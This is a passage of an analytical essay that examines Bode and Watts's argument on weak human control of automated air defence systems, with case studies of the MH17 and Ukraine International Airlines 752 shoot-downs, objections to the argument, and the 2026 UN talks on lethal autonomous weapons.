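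These rulings largely settle who was responsible, but they leave human control of the launcher much less clear. No member of the crew has publicly explained what the screen showed or which mode they were using. Bode and Watts raise the possibility that it was automatic or semi-automatic mode, and quote Zaloga as saying "It's all automatic after the launch starts". But that describes what happens once somebody has picked a target, and it would be true of many guided missiles. Their catalogue's response time for the Buk-M2 does not apply here either, because the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the missile came from an older version.

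The best-supported explanation is that the crew lacked information. The missing vehicles would have given them more, though perhaps not enough. Bode and Watts report a suspicion that older Buks were poor at recognising civilian aircraft because their designers had expected an all-out war with NATO. If so, the design was at fault because the system could do too little to identify its target. There isn't enough evidence to say whether automation also contributed.

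### Ukraine International Airlines 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran launched ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, after an American drone had killed General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counter-attack, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps moved air defence units to positions around Tehran. About four hours later, one of those units, a Tor-M1, fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's international airport. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting "human error".

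Bode and Watts rely mainly on statements and press reports from that month. They repeat an Iranian general's account, in which the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, had about ten seconds to interpret the data, and could not reach his superiors. They also infer that the Tor-M1 was in manual mode, since an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the system to have misclassified one as the other.

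"Meaning-less Human Control" does not mention the unit's misalignment, which Iran had already made public. In July 2020, seven months before the report was published, Iran's civil aviation authority announced that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north. Janes (2020), a defence publication, covered the finding at the time. DW, the German broadcaster, gave the error as 107 degrees, and Iran's final report of March 2021 gave it as 105. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a forensic team with access to classified intelligence, explains that the airport was south-east of the unit, but the airliner would have appeared on the operator's screen to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

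The Canadian team also set out the sequence of events, largely from Iran's own reports:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:12 | The aircraft takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies the contact as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to notify the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
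| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

By this account, the operator had 43 seconds between classifying the contact and firing, including 20 seconds after he tried to reach the centre. That is still very little time, but it is four times the general's figure. The sequence also supports Bode and Watts's inference about manual mode, because the operator sought approval, heard nothing and then made the decision himself.

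The report also quotes an expert who thought the operator should have been able to identify the aircraft from its speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor. That argument looks weaker now, because with the display turned by 105 degrees, the aircraft would not have appeared to be in that corridor. Its speed and altitude should still have raised doubts, and the Canadian team concluded that the misalignment alone should not have caused the shoot-down.

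Iran's July 2020 report described a chain of errors: the misalignment, the failed communication, the misidentification and the launch without permission. The report concluded that the aircraft would have been safe if any one of these had not happened, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. The Canadian team thought that the chain of command should have stopped these errors much earlier. Nine flights had left the airport before Flight 752 that night, four of them after the time Iran says the unit moved. Each of those four would probably have appeared to come from the wrong direction. Checking them with the operator's superiors, as Iran says its procedures required, would have given the operator and his superiors several chances to spot the misalignment.

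According to Iran, its military also had flight information for Flight 752, but it is unclear whether any of it reached the Tor-M1. *Command and Control Failures*, part of the Canadian analysis, points out that Iran never explained where the unit fitted into the network meant to carry such information.

Much of this relies on Iran's own account. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the Iranian scenario plausible but says Iran provided no evidence for it. Canada was not neutral either, as it was seeking reparations. Still, the Canadian team's main criticisms would apply even if every fact in Iran's account were true.

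On the available evidence, automation played a small part in the decision to fire. The system showed its operator false information, which is a problem of human-machine interaction, but it did so because the crew had set it up wrongly. Iran says the operator needed permission to fire, but nothing physically stopped him from launching without it. A technical lock might have saved the aircraft, but it could also have left the unit unable to defend itself whenever its communications failed.

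### What "human error" leaves out

Bode and Watts argue that operators at the bottom of the chain of command often take the blame for failures in how these systems are designed and operated. The Canadian findings on Flight 752 support this strongly. Introducing them, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, rejected the idea that Iran could hide behind "a handful of low-ranking scapegoats". But the findings mainly concern decisions by senior people, who put missile units on high alert beside an international airport, rated the risk of misidentification as low and kept the airspace open. These decisions would have been just as dangerous with a less automated weapon.

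The American case fits the argument less well, because the operators largely escaped punishment. The head of US Central Command issued a letter of censure to the officer who had advised Rogers, but Crowe recommended against it and the defense secretary had it withdrawn. Crowe defended both the crew and the machine, and assigned the main responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle.

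Loosened rules of engagement explain part of what happened in 1988. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the frigate's captain had decided not to fire at it. The Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. This made captains more likely to fire at a harmless aircraft, whatever system they had. Where Rogers took his ship also mattered. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American association that records diplomats' oral histories, places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, in pursuit of gunboats. Its crew was telling aircraft by radio that the ship was in international waters.

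Stress and inexperience also contributed. During the battle one of the cruiser's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell in the control room. The officer coordinating air defence had not finished qualifying for his post, and investigators thought his perceived weakness had allowed the tactical information coordinator to take the lead. Bode and Watts accept that such factors matter, but argue that even well-trained crews struggle with complex systems under pressure. This is a fair argument for the *Vincennes*, whose crew was mostly experienced, but it is harder to assess for the other two cases because little is known about how those crews were trained.

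Poor information about civilian flights is a more consistent explanation. The *Vincennes* had an airline timetable, but the flight was late. The ship had too few suitable radios to talk to air traffic controllers while also monitoring the emergency frequency. Its warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to listen to that frequency. The Buk crew apparently had no connection to civilian air traffic control, and the Tor-M1's operator either had no information about Flight 752 or did not use it. Better links to air traffic control would have helped in all three cases, but would probably require more automation, since a crew in combat can't follow hundreds of flights by hand.

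Closing the airspace would have prevented the disasters of 2014 and 2020. In 2014 Ukraine kept its airspace open to airliners despite the earlier shoot-downs, and all but one airline kept to their usual routes. In 2020 the US aviation regulator banned American carriers from Tehran's airspace about two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off, but Ukraine was not on the regulator's distribution list, and Iran sent airlines no warning.

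Bode and Watts say their cases are representative of similar ones, including Korean Air Lines 007, which the Soviet Union shot down in 1983. But a Soviet fighter pilot, not an air defence crew, fired the missiles that brought it down.

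## From the incidents to a norm: the argument, the objections and the weapons talks

The shoot-downs can show that operators sometimes lose control of air defence systems. Bode and Watts make a larger claim, that the states using these systems have quietly come to treat weak control as normal. They say such a norm can hold within a particular group without being universal. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) distinguishes legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations, from social norms, which are often unwritten and rarely discussed in public. The norm here is a social one, so Bode and Watts have to show that armed forces regard weak control as good enough, but not that any government thinks the law allows it.

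### The argument and its evidence

"Meaning-less Human Control" argues that automation turned the operator from a controller into a supervisor, and that states tacitly accepted this reduced role by adding more automation even though they knew the change caused problems. It argues that this acceptance became a norm, which now undercuts attempts to write human control into a treaty.

The evidence for the changed role is strong for the Patriot and thin for most of the other systems in the catalogue. The evidence on what states knew is mostly American. According to Bode and Watts, the US Army knew before 2003 that the Patriot sometimes misclassified contacts, but it kept promising a technical fix instead of warning its crews. After the shoot-downs, a review at the Army Research Laboratory found that the Army had automated functions "without due regard for the consequences for human performance".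 Bode and Watts offer little comparable evidence for Russia, China or Iran.

It is harder to say whether continuing to use these systems amounts to acceptance. The US Army called the Patriot's rate of friendly fire "unacceptable", the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, and the Navy changed the Aegis displays after 1988. Bode and Watts regard such responses as tactical changes that never led to a fundamental rethink. They have a point, since an armed force can deplore an accident and still keep the operator's role that made it likely. But it may also think the role is badly designed and not have found a better one.

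A few public statements by governments are better evidence. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a question to the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. He named the Phalanx as one of a few defensive systems that could acquire targets themselves, but said a person still had to authorise the shot. He evidently thought this was enough. In 2020 the American delegation at the UN talks cited decades of "substantial State practice" in using autonomous functions in weapons, in a passage that Watts quotes. Here a government brought existing weapons into the debate about future ones, much as Bode and Watts would expect. But both statements were public, so the norm may be less unspoken than Bode and Watts suggest.

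The argument has the least evidence for its step from acceptance to a shared norm. Bode and Watts argue that as automatic systems spread to more countries, a standard for the operator's role spread with them. But a navy can buy a Phalanx because it works, without adopting a view of what its crew should do. Better evidence would come from rules of engagement, training manuals and interviews with officers, though armed forces keep much of that secret.

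### The "affirmative human decision"

An American rule shows how practice could determine what a legal phrase means. According to Bode and Watts, US law since 1987 has barred ballistic missile defences such as the Patriot from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined an affirmative human decision. Hawley thought that the rule had made little difference to how the Army designed or ran such systems, and that the Army could satisfy it by having "a warm body" at the control station.

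The loss of the F/A-18 shows why the missing definition matters. In Hawley's account, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, and one of them fired because the system was in automatic mode. Nobody had decided to shoot. The officer's order might count as an affirmative human decision under a loose reading of the rule, but it could not under a strict one.

Practice can also make such a rule stricter. After the Air Force required its own controller to approve each Patriot engagement, control became much tighter even though the words in the statute stayed the same. This supports the idea that practice gives the phrase its meaning, but weakens the suggestion that the meaning only erodes.

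### Three conditions, and a system that fires in six seconds

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a targeting decision:

1. The operator understands how the system works and chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. The operator understands the situation well enough.
3. The operator can scrutinise the system's output instead of over-trusting it, for example by checking it against other sources of intelligence.

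The operator must also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions hard limits on the development of autonomous weapons, and describe them as a "technological Rubicon". They argue that this would also help armed forces, because operators are now unintentionally "set up to fail". They also want states to open their current practices to scrutiny, and researchers to examine other weapons, such as counter-drone systems and fire-and-forget missiles. They say rigorous training is necessary but "not a panacea", because some of the difficulty comes from the complexity of the job.

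The Tornado case shows why the conditions are attractive. The Patriot crew had not trained to spot false alarms and had almost nothing to check the radar symbol against. But a second source helps only if its errors are independent of the first's, and on 2 April 2003 the same interference may have misled several Patriot units at once.

A close-in system that fires six seconds after detecting a missile could meet the first condition, because its operator can learn its weaknesses beforehand. It could partly meet the second if the operator has been watching the area and knows that no friendly aircraft is due. It could not meet the third for each shot, because nobody can notice a new contact, consult another source, weigh the two and abort in six seconds. Applied strictly, the conditions would therefore rule out automatic mode against the missiles that navies bought the system to stop.

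Bode and Watts do not exempt last-resort defence or call on states to withdraw it. One solution would be for a commander to check the area before switching on automatic mode, which could then run for a short time, in a narrow sector, against objects that fly in ways no crewed aircraft could. This seems the most workable answer, but it relies on limits set in advance, which Bode and Watts insist must not outweigh the operator's decision.

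The conditions are much easier to meet when the target might be an aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* had more than three, and the Tor-M1's operator had 43 seconds. A rule requiring real scrutiny of any contact that could be a crewed aircraft would address the deaths in these cases and still allow missile defence. The rule could not rely on the system's own label, because the Patriot labelled the Tornado a missile.

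### Objections

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had in effect objected to Bode and Watts's argument before they published it, by judging that the Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control. It reasoned partly that these weapons shoot at munitions, not people. The Patriot cases show the weakness in this reasoning, because a limit on targets depends on correct classification, and the Patriot system destroyed both jets after mistaking them for missiles. But neither the Phalanx nor Iron Dome caused any of the five shoot-downs that Bode and Watts study, so their cases do not refute the Campaign's judgement of those two systems.

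Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, sees human control as spread across the whole targeting process, with the decision at the console as the last of many steps. Bode and Watts accept this but give priority to the last step, where force is used. The incidents support Ekelhof's view on this point. People had set the Patriot's criteria too broadly before the Tornado took off, and Iranian commanders had put a missile unit beside an open airport. Better decisions at these earlier stages would probably have done more to prevent the shootdowns than a more sceptical operator. But those earlier controls failed, which is a reason to want a capable operator as well.

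Some governments deny that the law requires an operator to control each attack. Commenting on the UN expert group's final report in September 2026, Turkey said that its references to control created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control", according to a UN transcript. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, also uses a looser test, requiring designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Watts calls this ambiguous and possibly elastic. The American delegation has described air defences as "defensive autonomous weapon systems", so it has not tried to exclude them from that category. The legal objection does little to weaken Bode and Watts's argument, because they are asking for new law. But a state can reject their conditions without breaking any rule it recognises.

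The cases are also all failures, so they can't show how often control fails. Bode and Watts chose them because investigations and press coverage reveal far more about the operators than is usually public. That is a fair reason, but a norm concerns routine practice, so studying the thousands of uneventful shifts would be more informative than studying five disasters. The incidents can show how control breaks down, but the claim about what states find acceptable needs other evidence.

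Continued use may also show only that states see no alternative. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who directed the US Missile Defense Agency, said that given the speeds and reaction times involved, there was "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. Bode and Watts reply that the supposed need for speed has worked like a self-fulfilling prophecy. But a crew with a missile seconds away does need speed, so a better reply is that armed forces sometimes keep automation where they don't need it. In 2003 Patriot crews used a largely automatic protocol designed for heavy missile attacks, in a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Habit explains that better than necessity, though one war is not enough to show that a norm exists among dozens of states.

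### From air defence to drones and decision support

Bode developed the theory in a 2023 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, which contrasts norms that grow out of practice with norms that come from public deliberation. In her 2025 policy note, written for a commission set up by the Dutch government, she applies it first to air defence, then to loitering munitions and to software that helps commanders find targets and choose a course of action.

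Loitering munitions strengthen the argument in one respect, because necessity is a weaker excuse for leaving the operator out. The models aimed at people that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, and such a weapon is seldom a last defence against something seconds away. At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions, and many models seem able to attack without human approval, even if their makers describe a person in or on the loop. But the evidence on actual use is poor. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer denied this, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

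Bode still holds that states appear to accept a reduced form of human control, but she now adds that they did not intend this and that it built up through separate choices over decades. Her remedies have changed more. Instead of three hard legal limits, she recommends that states specify each person's role in the process, such as catching errors, stopping the system in an emergency or preserving accountability. She wants states to assign these roles across a system's whole life, not only at the point of use, which brings her closer to Ekelhof. She also suggests different thresholds for different levels of risk, which could allow a ship's last-resort gun more automation than a system that might shoot at aircraft.

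Watts was more cautious in his evidence to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, saying that operators "appear" to have struggled to exercise control "in certain situations". He also acknowledged that one generally cannot tell from open sources whether a weapon is autonomous in use, because "the operator's role in authorising a strike cannot be verified". He asked the British government to publish more about how people work with such systems. He suggested as a possible model an American presentation at the UN talks on the operator's role in a land-based defence against rockets, artillery and mortars.

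### The UN talks in late 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one country can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of an instrument but did not settle whether it would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the UN's transcript of a later meeting. On 21 November the convention's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that there was no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but their proposal did not succeed.

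The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows how far the experts had provisionally agreed nine months before their final report. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets its target parameters in advance. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition. It is less clear whether a Patriot counts at all times, because it has an automatic mode, or only while that mode is on. The draft also leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could later exempt air defences altogether.

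If the definition applies only to systems in automatic use, it misses most of the incidents that Bode and Watts study. People chose to fire at the Tornado, Iran Air 655 and Flight 752. The F/A-18 would probably fall within the definition if Hawley's account is right, and nobody has established which mode the crew used against Malaysia Airlines 17. A sentence in an earlier draft came closer to Bode and Watts's concern by extending the definition to weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation". That might have covered an operator who merely approves whatever the machine proposes. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported the sentence, but the December 2025 draft has no equivalent.

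On human control, the draft's central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. Some of the supporting measures resemble Bode and Watts's conditions:

| Bode and Watts's condition | Nearest provision in the December 2025 draft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Training on its capabilities and limitations, and understandable interfaces | A duty to make its effects explainable |
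| Understanding the situation | Effects that those responsible can anticipate, with limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements | A duty to understand the situation before each attack |
| Scrutinising its output | Measures against automation bias "as much as possible" | Time to check, or a second source of information |

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), issued under the shorter name Stop Killer Robots, the Campaign called users' functional understanding "a key component of meaningful human control" and welcomed the measures on interfaces and training. Those measures are recommendations, however, introduced by "should". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human judgement and control. The 2025 draft contains no such explicit ban. In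 its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for one, and for the return of deleted wording on predictable and explainable effects.

A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, within a set area, under supervision and with a working off switch could probably satisfy the draft. The experts settled on a position close to the Campaign's 2020 view of the Phalanx, that tight limits can make up for the operator's small role. Bode and Watts could fairly see this as practice shaping the rules.

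There is less evidence that such a norm has held back the treaty itself. In March, bdnews24 (2026) reported that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. The convention gives each of them a veto. Their interest in developing these weapons freely would explain the deadlock even if no air defence system had ever been automated. Decades of practice with air defences give them a convenient precedent, but that practice is probably not why they oppose new rules.
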